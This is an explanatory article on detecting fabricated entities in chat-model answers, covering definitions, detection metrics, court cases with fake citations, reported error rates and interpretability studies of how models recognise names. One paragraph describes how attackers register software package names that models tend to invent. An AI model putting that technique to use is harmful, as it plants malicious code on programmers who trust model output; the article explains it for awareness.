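# Detecting fabricated entities in deployed chat models

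## What fabricated entities are and how detectors are scored

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Their answers are fluent and often correct, but occasionally contain fabricated entities, such as a court case that no court decided or a real date attached to the wrong event. A detector scores each name, date or reference in an answer by how likely it is to be false, ideally while the assistant is still producing the answer.

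Suppose a user asks about the rights of criminal defendants in the United States and receives this reply, made up here for illustration:

> In Gideon v. Wainwright (1963), the Supreme Court held that states must provide a lawyer to felony defendants who cannot afford one. Tarrant v. Ellsmoor (1974) extended that right to parole hearings. In Mapp v. Ohio (1961), the Court held that police must warn suspects of their right to remain silent before questioning them.

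The sentence about Gideon is correct. There is no case called Tarrant v. Ellsmoor. Mapp v. Ohio is a real decision, but it concerns evidence that police obtain through an unlawful search. The rule about warnings comes from Miranda v. Arizona, decided five years later.

An *entity* is a specific checkable item in a text, such as a person, organisation, place, date, quantity, legal case or reference. In the reply, the case names, the years and the Supreme Court are all entities. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) counts an entity as correct only if it exists and is right in the sentence where it appears. Tarrant v. Ellsmoor does not exist, so it is an *invented entity*. Mapp v. Ohio exists but is false in its sentence, so it is a *misused entity*. *Fabricated entity* covers both. This is a little broader than the everyday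 meaning, and a lawyer who checked only whether each case exists would catch Tarrant but miss Mapp.

The sentence about Mapp is also a *relational error*, a false statement made entirely of real entities. The error is fairly clearly in one name, since replacing it with Miranda makes the sentence true. Other relational errors can't be traced to one name. In "Justice Hugo Black dissented in Gideon v. Wainwright," the error is in the verb. Black wrote the Court's opinion and nobody dissented, so no other judge's name would make the sentence true. Obeso and colleagues treat such errors as the central limit on what entity-level detection can find. Their own labels sometimes cover a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", when the error can't be traced to a single name or number. The boundary between these two kinds of error is blurry, and two careful annotators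 could draw it in different places.

Fabricated entities are one kind of what most of the research literature calls *hallucination*, plausible model output that is false or unsupported. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) would limit it to errors that a model states with confidence, which excludes wrong answers that express doubt. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures hallucination against the model's training data and the user's input, not against the truth. Under that definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host after the 2024 Paris games. "Tokyo" is still wrong for the user, and it counts as a misused entity whatever the cause.

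### How a model produces an answer, and what it leaves behind

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and it produces them one at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything it has produced so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. In the notation of Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, the probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

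p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

After "Gideon v.", the model likely puts almost all of the probability on the beginning of "Wainwright", because the two names appear together so often in legal writing. The training text has no such continuation for "Tarrant v.", but the probabilities still have to add up to one, so the model outputs some token anyway, probably one that looks like the start of a surname. This procedure doesn't check a list of cases or mark the made-up name as different from the real one.

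*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) traces part of the problem to step-by-step prediction, which favours local fluency over factual consistency. Gaps and mistakes in the training text also contribute, as does training that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that early language models' errors were easier to notice because the text was often visibly garbled. Nearly every output is now fluent, so fluency no longer helps readers tell accurate statements from false ones. Kim and colleagues argue that a false statement in a confident tone gives the reader no cue to check it.

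A detector therefore needs some other trace. The token probabilities are an obvious candidate, but they are hard to interpret on their own, because probability also spreads out when several wordings would do equally well. *Semantic entropy* is an attempt to get round this. It measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when the same question is sampled repeatedly. The software groups the sampled answers by meaning, takes the share p(c) of answers in each group c, and computes

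H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Pesaranghader and Li give the example of five answers to a question about a bank's profits, of which four agree and one contradicts them. The entropy is about 0.50. It would be zero if all five agreed, even if the model had repeated the same false answer five times, which is the measure's weakness.

Detectors can also use the model's internal computations. To produce each token, the model's successive layers compute long lists of numbers, called *activations* or hidden states, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token. Activations contain much more information than the output text, which shows only the chosen token, and they may include some trace of whether the model has encountered a name before. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a property, here fabrication, from these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each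 number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A *LoRA probe* is trained together with low-rank adapters, which are small weight matrices added inside the model. The adapters give the probe more information to use, but they can also change the model's output. Both kinds of probe require access to the model's internals. A company that runs its own model has this access, but a customer who uses the model over the internet usually receives only text.

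Readers care about whole entities, so a probe's token scores have to be combined. The run of tokens that makes up one entity in an answer is its *entity span*. Obeso and colleagues give each span the highest score among its tokens. An average would lower the score when only some of the tokens are wrong, as might happen with the last two digits in "born in 2002". Where a span begins and ends is partly a matter of choice, since "Tarrant v. Ellsmoor (1974)" could count as one entity or as a name and a date.

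### World knowledge and supplied documents

So far "false" has meant false about the world. But users often give a chat assistant a text and want an answer that keeps to it, and that answer is judged against the text. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the hypothetical example of a text that gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and an answer that gives 1998. The answer is correct about the world but fails this standard because it contradicts the text. An answer of 2001 would meet the standard despite being false about the world.

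Fabricated entities, as defined above, are errors against world knowledge. Other hallucinations depart from the text in the prompt, and a detector for one kind may not detect the other. CH-Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, built probes for content that departs from the prompt, which contains everything needed to check it. Obeso and colleagues targeted entities that are false about the world, where the evidence could be anywhere. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every definition in the field assumes some reference for what is true, often without naming it. They question what a claim to have cut hallucinations by 40% can mean until that reference is named.

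The two standards can both apply to a single answer. When an assistant searches the web before it replies, the pages it retrieves become supplied documents, but the user still wants to know whether the case exists.

Many papers call the two kinds of error "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but the terms need care because papers define them differently. The widely cited *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines both relative to a source document. Intrinsic errors contradict the document, while extrinsic content is anything the document neither supports nor contradicts, and may be true. Bang and colleagues keep "intrinsic" for conflicts with the input but use "extrinsic" for conflicts with the training data. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses "extrinsic" for statements that are false about the real world.

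Suppose a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, without supplying a document, and the assistant names Charles Dickens. Under either of those newer usages the error is extrinsic, but Alansari and Luqman use the same answer as an example of an intrinsic error. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) also uses "intrinsic" for a mismatch between what the model has learned and the facts, and *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses it for contradictions of either the source text or the training data. Readers who compare two papers by these labels may therefore be comparing opposite kinds of error. The plain descriptions "errors against world knowledge" and "errors against a supplied document" avoid this problem.

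### Recall, precision and the other scores

To test a detector, researchers need a set of entities whose status they already know. The detector gives each entity a score, and somebody chooses a threshold above which the system raises a flag. Imagine 100 entities from an assistant's answers, of which checkers have found 10 to be fabricated, and a detector that flags 16:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
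|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Correct | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Suppose 10 of 100 entities are fabricated, and a detector flags 7 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 correct entities. The *base rate* is the share of all entities that are fabricated (10 of 100, or 10%). *Recall* is the share of fabricated entities that the detector flags (7 of 10, or 70%). The *false positive rate* is the share of correct entities that it flags (9 of 90, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of flagged entities that are fabricated (7 of 16, or about 44%).

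The last two figures are easy to confuse. The nine false alarms are only 10% of the 90 correct entities but more than half of the 16 flags. A detector with a modest false positive rate can therefore be wrong most of the time when it raises a flag, and this becomes more likely as fabrications get rarer. Plain accuracy is misleading here, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 90 of the 100 entities correctly.

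All of these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the detector flag more fabrications, but also more correct entities. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC is also the probability that the detector scores a random fabricated entity above a random correct one. In the example, 10 fabricated and 90 correct entities make 900 pairs of one fabricated and one correct entity. If the fabricated entity has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.90. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

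The AUC summarizes performance over every threshold, including many that nobody would use. Obeso and colleagues therefore also report recall at a fixed false positive rate of 10%, a measure closer to what a user would experience. The detector in the table has a recall of 70% at that rate.

It also matters whether a detector is scored on whole responses or on individual entities. Agnimo and colleagues score whole responses, and in one of their tasks a single unsupported passage makes a response fail. An AUC of 0.80 for responses therefore measures something different from an AUC of 0.80 for entities.

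### What changes in a deployed system

Users of a deployed chat model usually read an answer as it appears on the screen. If a detector warns them only at the end, they may already have copied a fabricated case, such as Tarrant v. Ellsmoor, into a draft. *Streaming detection* scores each token as the answer is being written, which also allows the system to stop partway and decline to answer. *Abstention* means that a model or system declines to answer instead of guessing.

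Some methods that do well enough in a laboratory are too slow or need too much computation for deployed chat models. In the version of semantic entropy that Obeso and colleagues adapted to long answers, the model generates ten further continuations for every entity tested. An answer with twenty entities therefore requires generating 200 extra continuations and comparing their meanings. By contrast, a probe on the model writing the answer uses numbers that the model computes anyway.

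A deployed detector has no verified answers to compare a model's output against. Pesaranghader and Li sort detection methods by whether they need such answers, and only methods that don't need them work on questions nobody has asked before. An operator can estimate precision by looking up a sample of the flagged entities, but recall is much harder to estimate because the missed fabrications are scattered, unmarked, among far more correct entities. The operator has to choose the threshold before deployment, using labelled answers to questions that may not resemble what users ask.

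## The harm fabricated entities do and how often they occur

Courts keep the clearest public record of the harm. Lawyers have to name the cases they rely on, the judge and the other side can look them up, and a judge who can't find a case may say so in a published decision.

The Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior prosecutor in England had relied on a precedent that doesn't exist while acting for the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales. Two senior High Court judges called the explanation for the mistake "unsatisfactory", according to extracts from the report in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have opened a chatbot. Some search engines now put an AI-written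 answer above the ordinary results, so people can come across a fabricated case when they only meant to look something up.

Fabrications in legal filings can include witnesses and testimony as well as precedents. *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a September 2026 case in which a defence lawyer filed a brief containing police testimony that nobody gave, from witnesses who don't exist. The lawyer was appealing the murder conviction of a client sentenced to life, and had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The invented material apparently included statements that the shooter wore dark pants and a white shirt. The state's Supreme Court held the lawyer in contempt, imposed a $5,000 fine and said it would refer the matter to a disciplinary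 board.

These witnesses count as fabricated by either standard of truth, since no such people testified and the documents in the prompt presumably didn't mention them. Searching the transcript for each name would have exposed the problem in minutes. The lawyer called it an honest mistake. A public defender now represents the client, and the appeal is still pending.

Opposing lawyers have the strongest reason to look up a doubtful case, but they are a weak safeguard if both sides rely on unchecked citations. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, attorneys for both sides cited fabricated precedents, at least six in all. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that the judge removed the lawyers from the case, fined them and revoked their temporary permission to appear in the court. Fabricated citations also make extra work for lawyers who did nothing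 wrong. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks such cases in the United Kingdom, told the Guardian that barristers now have to spend time checking whether the authorities in their case papers are real.

### What a count of court cases can show

In February 2025, Lee knew of two or three British cases. By late October 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100, and the prosecutor's case brought the total to 101. Employment tribunals account for 24 of the first 100 and the High Court for 17. Most of the others come from the First-tier and Upper Tribunals, which hear disputes with public bodies over matters such as immigration and tax.

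The list mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed errors. Lee warns that an entry doesn't establish that anybody used AI, let alone acted dishonestly, and that the total counts research entries, which may not all be separate judgments. Some of the false citations could be ordinary human mistakes. The list also misses cases. Lee told the Guardian that it may be the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower courts never publish their decisions. A fabricated case that nobody looked up wouldn't appear in any decision.

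The growth from three entries to 100 is hard to interpret for the same reasons. More people are probably using AI to prepare their cases, but judges have also become more suspicious, and Lee has had longer to search. By Lee's provisional classification, 64% of the entries involve people or companies without a lawyer (including lawyers who represented themselves), 18% involve lawyers or law firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. These shares don't show whether lawyers are more careful, because nobody knows how many documents each group filed with the help of AI. The list is good evidence that the problem is real and has spread across many kinds of court, but it can't be used to calculate a rate.

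### Harm outside the courts

Invented references also appear in official documents. In May 2026 the technology news site Techdirt reported that South Africa had used AI to write a national AI policy that contained fake citations. The government has since withdrawn the policy. Scientific papers can have the same problem. An invented reference makes a claim look supported by a source the reader could check, when that source doesn't exist. Other researchers may then copy the reference into their own papers without looking for the source, and a search for the title will then find several mentions that seem independent.

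Fabricated entities can harm people and organisations that have never used the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five supposed EFF experts within two months, including a "Sarah Chen" and a "Mikko Kopponen". EFF employs none of the five. After EFF tried to contact the site, the site published another story quoting an EFF executive director who doesn't exist either. In a complaint that Techdirt republished in June 2026, EFF said that false quotations misstate its positions and make the public and reputable journalists trust it less. EFF suspects AI but hasn't shown that a model wrote the articles. Ordinary fraud could produce the same result, though the mixture of a real organisation, a plausible name and a bland quotation is typical of language models.

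Attackers can exploit software package names that models invent. Programs usually depend on packages, which are ready-made components that programmers download by name from public repositories. If a model's code calls for a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails and the programmer notices. But most of these repositories let anyone register an unused name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent and wait for somebody to run the model's instructions. The attacker can find likely names by asking a model programmers' questions and noting which invented packages come up repeatedly. Once the attacker has registered a name, checking whether the package exists no longer reveals that the model invented it.

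In medicine, the dangerous entity may be a quantity. An answer that names the right drug but gives ten times the right dose contains one misused entity among many correct ones. A pharmacist might spot the error at once, but a patient would have nothing to compare the dose with.

### Why users don't notice

Fabricated entities can mislead people because people usually treat specific detail as a sign of knowledge. A colleague who gives a case name and a year, for example, has probably seen the case. This inference works fairly well among people, because making up convincing details takes effort and risks embarrassment. It fails with a language model, which can invent a detail as easily as it can give a correct one. The confident tone that Kim and colleagues describe makes the invented detail even more convincing.

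Users also have trouble judging the answers, since many asked because they didn't know the answer themselves. The parts they recognise are often correct, which makes the rest more believable. In the made-up reply about defendants' rights, a reader who remembers Gideon v. Wainwright from school has some reason to trust the next sentence, about Tarrant v. Ellsmoor.

General warnings are of limited help. At the hearing in New Mexico, one of the justices asked the lawyer whether he watched the news, because lawyers' reliance on AI hallucinations was "an above-the-fold story every single day". But a user who has read those stories still knows only that some names in some answers are false, not which ones. Looking up every name takes away much of the time that the assistant saved, so a detector is useful to the extent that it tells the user which few to look up.

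### Error rates in ordinary ChatGPT use

How often users meet such errors depends on what they ask, so the most relevant measurements use real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), which reports the company's tests of its new model, includes one. OpenAI gave its models web access and ran them on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A separate AI model, also with web access, then identified the factual claims in each response and marked the major and minor errors.

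| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first two models in OpenAI's results reason at length before they answer, while the other two respond faster. By these figures, gpt-5-thinking makes roughly one wrong claim in every three responses, and its predecessor, o3, makes slightly more than one per response.

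To check the grading model, OpenAI asked people to assess the same claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That may be right, but disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%, and the true rate could easily be a few points higher or lower. The ranking of the models is more reliable than any single figure because the same grader assessed all of them.

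These rates help explain why users stop checking. If 4.5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, someone who looks up ten claims has a 63% chance of finding them all correct. After this happens a few times, most people would reasonably decide that checking is a waste of time.

OpenAI has kept changing how it measures errors. The online publication Aigazine, citing the system card for the later GPT-5.2 Thinking, reports a claim-level error rate of 0.8% for that model. The same comparison gives 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, which had scored 4.5% in August 2025. But the share of GPT-5 Thinking's responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the prompts or the grading more likely explains these differences than a change in the model, so the 4.5% and the 0.8% shouldn't be read as a trend.

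The system cards of 2026 contain less about everyday use. Their main factuality test uses conversations that users had flagged because an earlier model got something wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the new model's individual claims are 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but that its responses contain an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, which cancels most of the improvement for a user who relies on the whole response.

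In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported slightly fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported substantially fewer for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns in the later card that error rates on this test are much higher than in production. The test probably also makes new models look somewhat better than they are, because it consists of questions on which an older model failed. Those failures were partly due to chance, so a model no better than the older one would probably avoid some of them.

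OpenAI's other approach is closer to everyday use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company had the model write a new final reply for past ChatGPT conversations and used an automatic judge to look for several kinds of misbehaviour, including "fabricated facts". OpenAI describes the overall rate of fabricated facts as very low, but says the judge is less precise in this category than in others. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI noted that an apparent rise in fabricated facts may have been partly an artefact of removing users' personal details from the conversations. Because the category is one of several tests for deception and the judge works from the model's written reasoning, the judge may miss a false date that the model produced without any sign of doubt.

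None of these tests counts entities, and a single claim can contain several names and dates, so the base rate of fabricated entities in ordinary conversations remains unknown. A detector's precision depends heavily on that rate. The detector in the earlier worked example had a precision of 44% at a base rate of 10%, but its precision would drop to about 25% at a base rate of 4.5% and to about 5% at 0.8%.

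### Guessing on hard questions

Everyday conversations include many easy questions. Tests of difficult facts give much higher error rates, and the size of the figure depends heavily on what the tester divides by. The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, with factual questions on a broad range of topics, and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

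The rate excludes correct answers and measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. In November 2026 it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

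A rate of 59% is the share of wrong guesses among the questions the model fails to answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, it gives a wrong answer to about 18% of all the questions. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, which still guesses more often than not when it doesn't know the answer.

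Older results from OpenAI make it possible to compare the different ways of counting. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and the GPT-5 card gives the share that each model got right and wrong without web access. The remainder, apparently, are questions that the model declined. The last two columns here follow from those figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
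|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% | 42% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |

OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" for the "Wrong" column, while Artificial Analysis uses it for something like the next-to-last column. By either measure gpt-5-thinking-mini does better than the larger gpt-5-thinking, because it declines half the questions. But when it answers, it is wrong more often, 54% of the time against 42%. This error rate among answered questions matters most to a user reading an answer, and to the designer of a detector, which sees only the answers a model gives. A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is good evidence that a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, but much weaker evidence that the names and dates in its answers are right.

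Anthropic's results point to the same trade-off. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a hard set of 100 questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. It was presumably wrong on the remaining 27%, or about two-thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Newer models don't necessarily guess less. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has to answer from memory. It therefore gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

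## Why entities are easier to check than claims or whole answers

Anyone building a detector first has to decide whether it will score the whole answer, each claim in it, or each entity. The choice affects how early a warning can appear, how much work the checking takes, and which errors the detector can find.

### One reply marked up three ways

Take the made-up reply about defendants' rights again, now with a fourth sentence:

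> In Gideon v. Wainwright (1963), the Supreme Court held that states must provide a lawyer to felony defendants who cannot afford one. Tarrant v. Ellsmoor (1974) extended that right to parole hearings. In Mapp v. Ohio (1961), the Court held that police must warn suspects of their right to remain silent before questioning them. Justice Hugo Black dissented in Gideon.

A checker who judges whole answers would mark this one false and stop. Checkers who work by claims or by entities might produce something like this:

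| Sentence | Claims | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gideon dates from 1963: true. It requires states to provide a lawyer: true. | Gideon v. Wainwright, 1963, Supreme Court: correct |
| 2 | Tarrant dates from 1974: false. It extended the right to a lawyer to parole hearings: false. | Tarrant v. Ellsmoor, 1974: fabricated |
| 3 | Mapp dates from 1961: true. It requires police to warn suspects: false. | Mapp v. Ohio: fabricated (misused). 1961: correct |
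| 4 | Black dissented in Gideon: false. | Hugo Black, Gideon: arguably both correct |

The single verdict is right but of little use to the user, because it doesn't separate the sound first sentence from the invented case in the second. Ten good paragraphs with one wrong date would get the same verdict. Long answers make this worse. If 2% of entities were fabricated, independently, 55% of answers with 40 entities would contain at least one fabrication. A perfect whole-answer detector would reject all of those answers, usually because of one or two entities. A single verdict works well enough for short factual questions, where the answer makes only one claim. Obeso and colleagues point out that several earlier detection studies used such questions.

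Claims are closer to what people mean by truth, and only the list of claims records a definite error in the fourth sentence. But a list of claims is a rewritten version of the reply. For example, the second sentence contains "that right", which the checker has to replace with "the right to a lawyer" before looking it up. After the rewriting, it is unclear which words of the reply a false claim corresponds to, so software can't easily underline them or use them to train a detector. Checkers may also disagree about how many claims there are. Checking claims is also expensive, because a single sentence can yield tens of them, each of which may need several searches and model calls.

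Marking entities keeps the model's wording but ignores everything between the names. Changing "must" to "need not" in the first sentence would reverse its meaning but leave the case name, year and court the same. Entity marking also can't flag a faulty inference, such as a "therefore" that doesn't follow, because an inference isn't an entity.

### Scoring an entity as soon as it appears

Obeso and colleagues chose entities mainly because an entity is a span of tokens with a clear start and end. Each token in the span can take the entity's label, which gives a detector a training signal at every step. Liang and Wang (2025) make the same argument in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*. In the second sentence of the reply, a detector can score the case name as soon as the model has produced "Ellsmoor", before it produces "extended that right to parole hearings".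 A claim checker has to wait for the end of the sentence and then extract the claims.

This advantage is greatest for invented entities. If a model writes "In Mapp v. Ohio (1961)", a real case, and then wrongly credits it with the rule about warnings, the error appears only several words after the name. The activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it, so a detector reading them at "Ohio" can't use the rest of the sentence. It may still pick up some trace of what the model is likely to write next, and the user's question may already have narrowed the possibilities. The same error can be easier for a streaming detector to catch in "The rule about warnings comes from Mapp v. Ohio", because the claim is complete when the name appears.

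### Looking up whether an entity exists

A search of a legal database can usually show whether Tarrant v. Ellsmoor exists. It is harder to check the claim that Mapp v. Ohio requires police to warn suspects, because somebody has to read the decision and understand it. Scientific references, books and software packages are also easier to check than claims about them, since most are listed in public indexes. A Supreme Court case that appears in no legal database is almost certainly invented, but a failed search isn't always proof, since an index may be incomplete and many real people have left no public trace.

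Existence checks catch fewer kinds of fabrication than this example suggests. Obeso and colleagues sorted the entities in one model's long answers by type, and dates, people and organisations were the most common. An existence check can't catch a wrong date, because every date exists. The year 1974 is false in the reply only because the model attached it to a case that never happened. Similarly, a wrong dose of a drug is still a real quantity. A lookup by name also passes every real entity that the model misuses, including Mapp. Existence checks therefore work well for invented cases, references and packages, but are of little use for most other things that count as fabricated entities.

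### Directions for known and unknown entities

Entities also have the advantage that a model's activations differ between names it can supply facts about and names it can't, a signal that doesn't depend on an outside database. The best-known evidence comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large learned set:

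x ≈ a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Here *x* is the list of activations at one token, each *d* is a fixed direction, each *a* measures how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant. Training pushes most of the *a* values to zero. Researchers call the directions *features*, and many correspond to something a person can name.

To find features for recognition, Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked the models about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between. For each feature, they then measured how often it was active on the last token of the entity's name:

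known-entity score = share of known entities on which the feature is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

The unknown-entity score is the same difference with the sign reversed. A feature might score well on cities and badly on songs, so the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. They also excluded features that were often active on ordinary text. The best features were in the middle layers, around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model.

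The selected features reacted to small changes in a name. The known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan". The same pattern held for *12 Angry Men* and "20 Angry Men", and for "Yellow Submarine" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often.

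A feature can track recognition without having any effect on what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the chat version of the model answered questions:

x_new = x + αd

With the unknown-entity direction added, the 2-billion-parameter model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and even refused a question about a famous basketball player. Removing this direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The additions were about twice the size of the activations themselves, so they show what the direction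 can do under a large intervention rather than how much it does in an ordinary conversation.

The experiments also suggest how recognition affects the answer. Later parts of the model retrieve a fact about an entity by copying it from the entity's name to the place where the answer begins. They do this through attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to another. Ferrando and colleagues found that attention to unknown names is weaker. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a familiar name also weakened attention to that name, which would make stored facts harder to retrieve.

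The sparse autoencoders came from the base model, before any training as a chat assistant, yet their directions changed the chat model's refusals. The model seems to have learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names during its original training, and then to have learned to connect this distinction to declining during chat training. A model that has never learned to decline may therefore still contain a signal that a detector can read.

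### Default refusal and what happens when recognition misfires

Researchers have traced a related mechanism in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default whenever the model replies as a chat assistant. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. Known entities activate other features that suppress the first set, and the model then answers.

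In one test, the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model's reply was an apology that it had no definitive record of such a person. When given a sentence about Batkin to continue outside the chat format, it produced "Pickleball". Asked about Michael Jordan in the chat format, it answered "Basketball", and the features for being unable to answer were weak or inactive.

The researchers could change these outcomes. Strengthening the known-entity features in the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening the known-answer features in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But the interventions had to be strong, and activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The account probably leaves out a good part of what the model does.

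It may explain some confident inventions. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Andrej Karpathy didn't write, when asked for a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them far enough made the model decline. Apparently, familiarity with Karpathy's name was enough to switch off the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a paper. The model declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

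The most dangerous questions may therefore concern people and subjects that are only partly familiar to the model. The model refuses to answer when a name is completely unknown to it, and it usually has the right facts when a name is very familiar. A detector also has to check more than the subject of the question, since "Karpathy" and the paper's title are both familiar and the error is in attributing the paper to Karpathy.

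In some other models, the push to answer seems to come first. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definitive answer, while others came with a document that lacked the necessary information. Just before the model produced its first token, they computed

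Δ = score of the likeliest token that begins an answer − score of the likeliest token that begins an abstention

A positive Δ means the model is about to answer. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, so the models were computing something relevant to the decision. But Δ was positive or zero for 27% of the unanswerable questions. In these models, the parts that favour answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and often too weakly to reverse the outcome.

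Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the activations of these parts. It made the right choice about whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on Δ alone. This is encouraging for detection, because a separate classifier made better use of the information inside the model than the model's own decision did. But most of the questions weren't about unfamiliar names, so the result supports the general idea more than its application to entities.

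### A replication on a larger model

The models in these experiments are small or fairly old, and recognition might work differently in newer ones. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search for an entity-recognition feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814. As in Gemma, the signal was strongest around the middle of the model.

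A plain probe did at least as well, with an AUC of 0.887. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.731 to 0.898 for the feature and 0.823 to 0.941 for the probe), so the test doesn't establish that the probe is better. But there is little reason to train a sparse autoencoder just to build a detector, because a probe can find the signal without a named feature. A named feature may still help researchers understand the signal.

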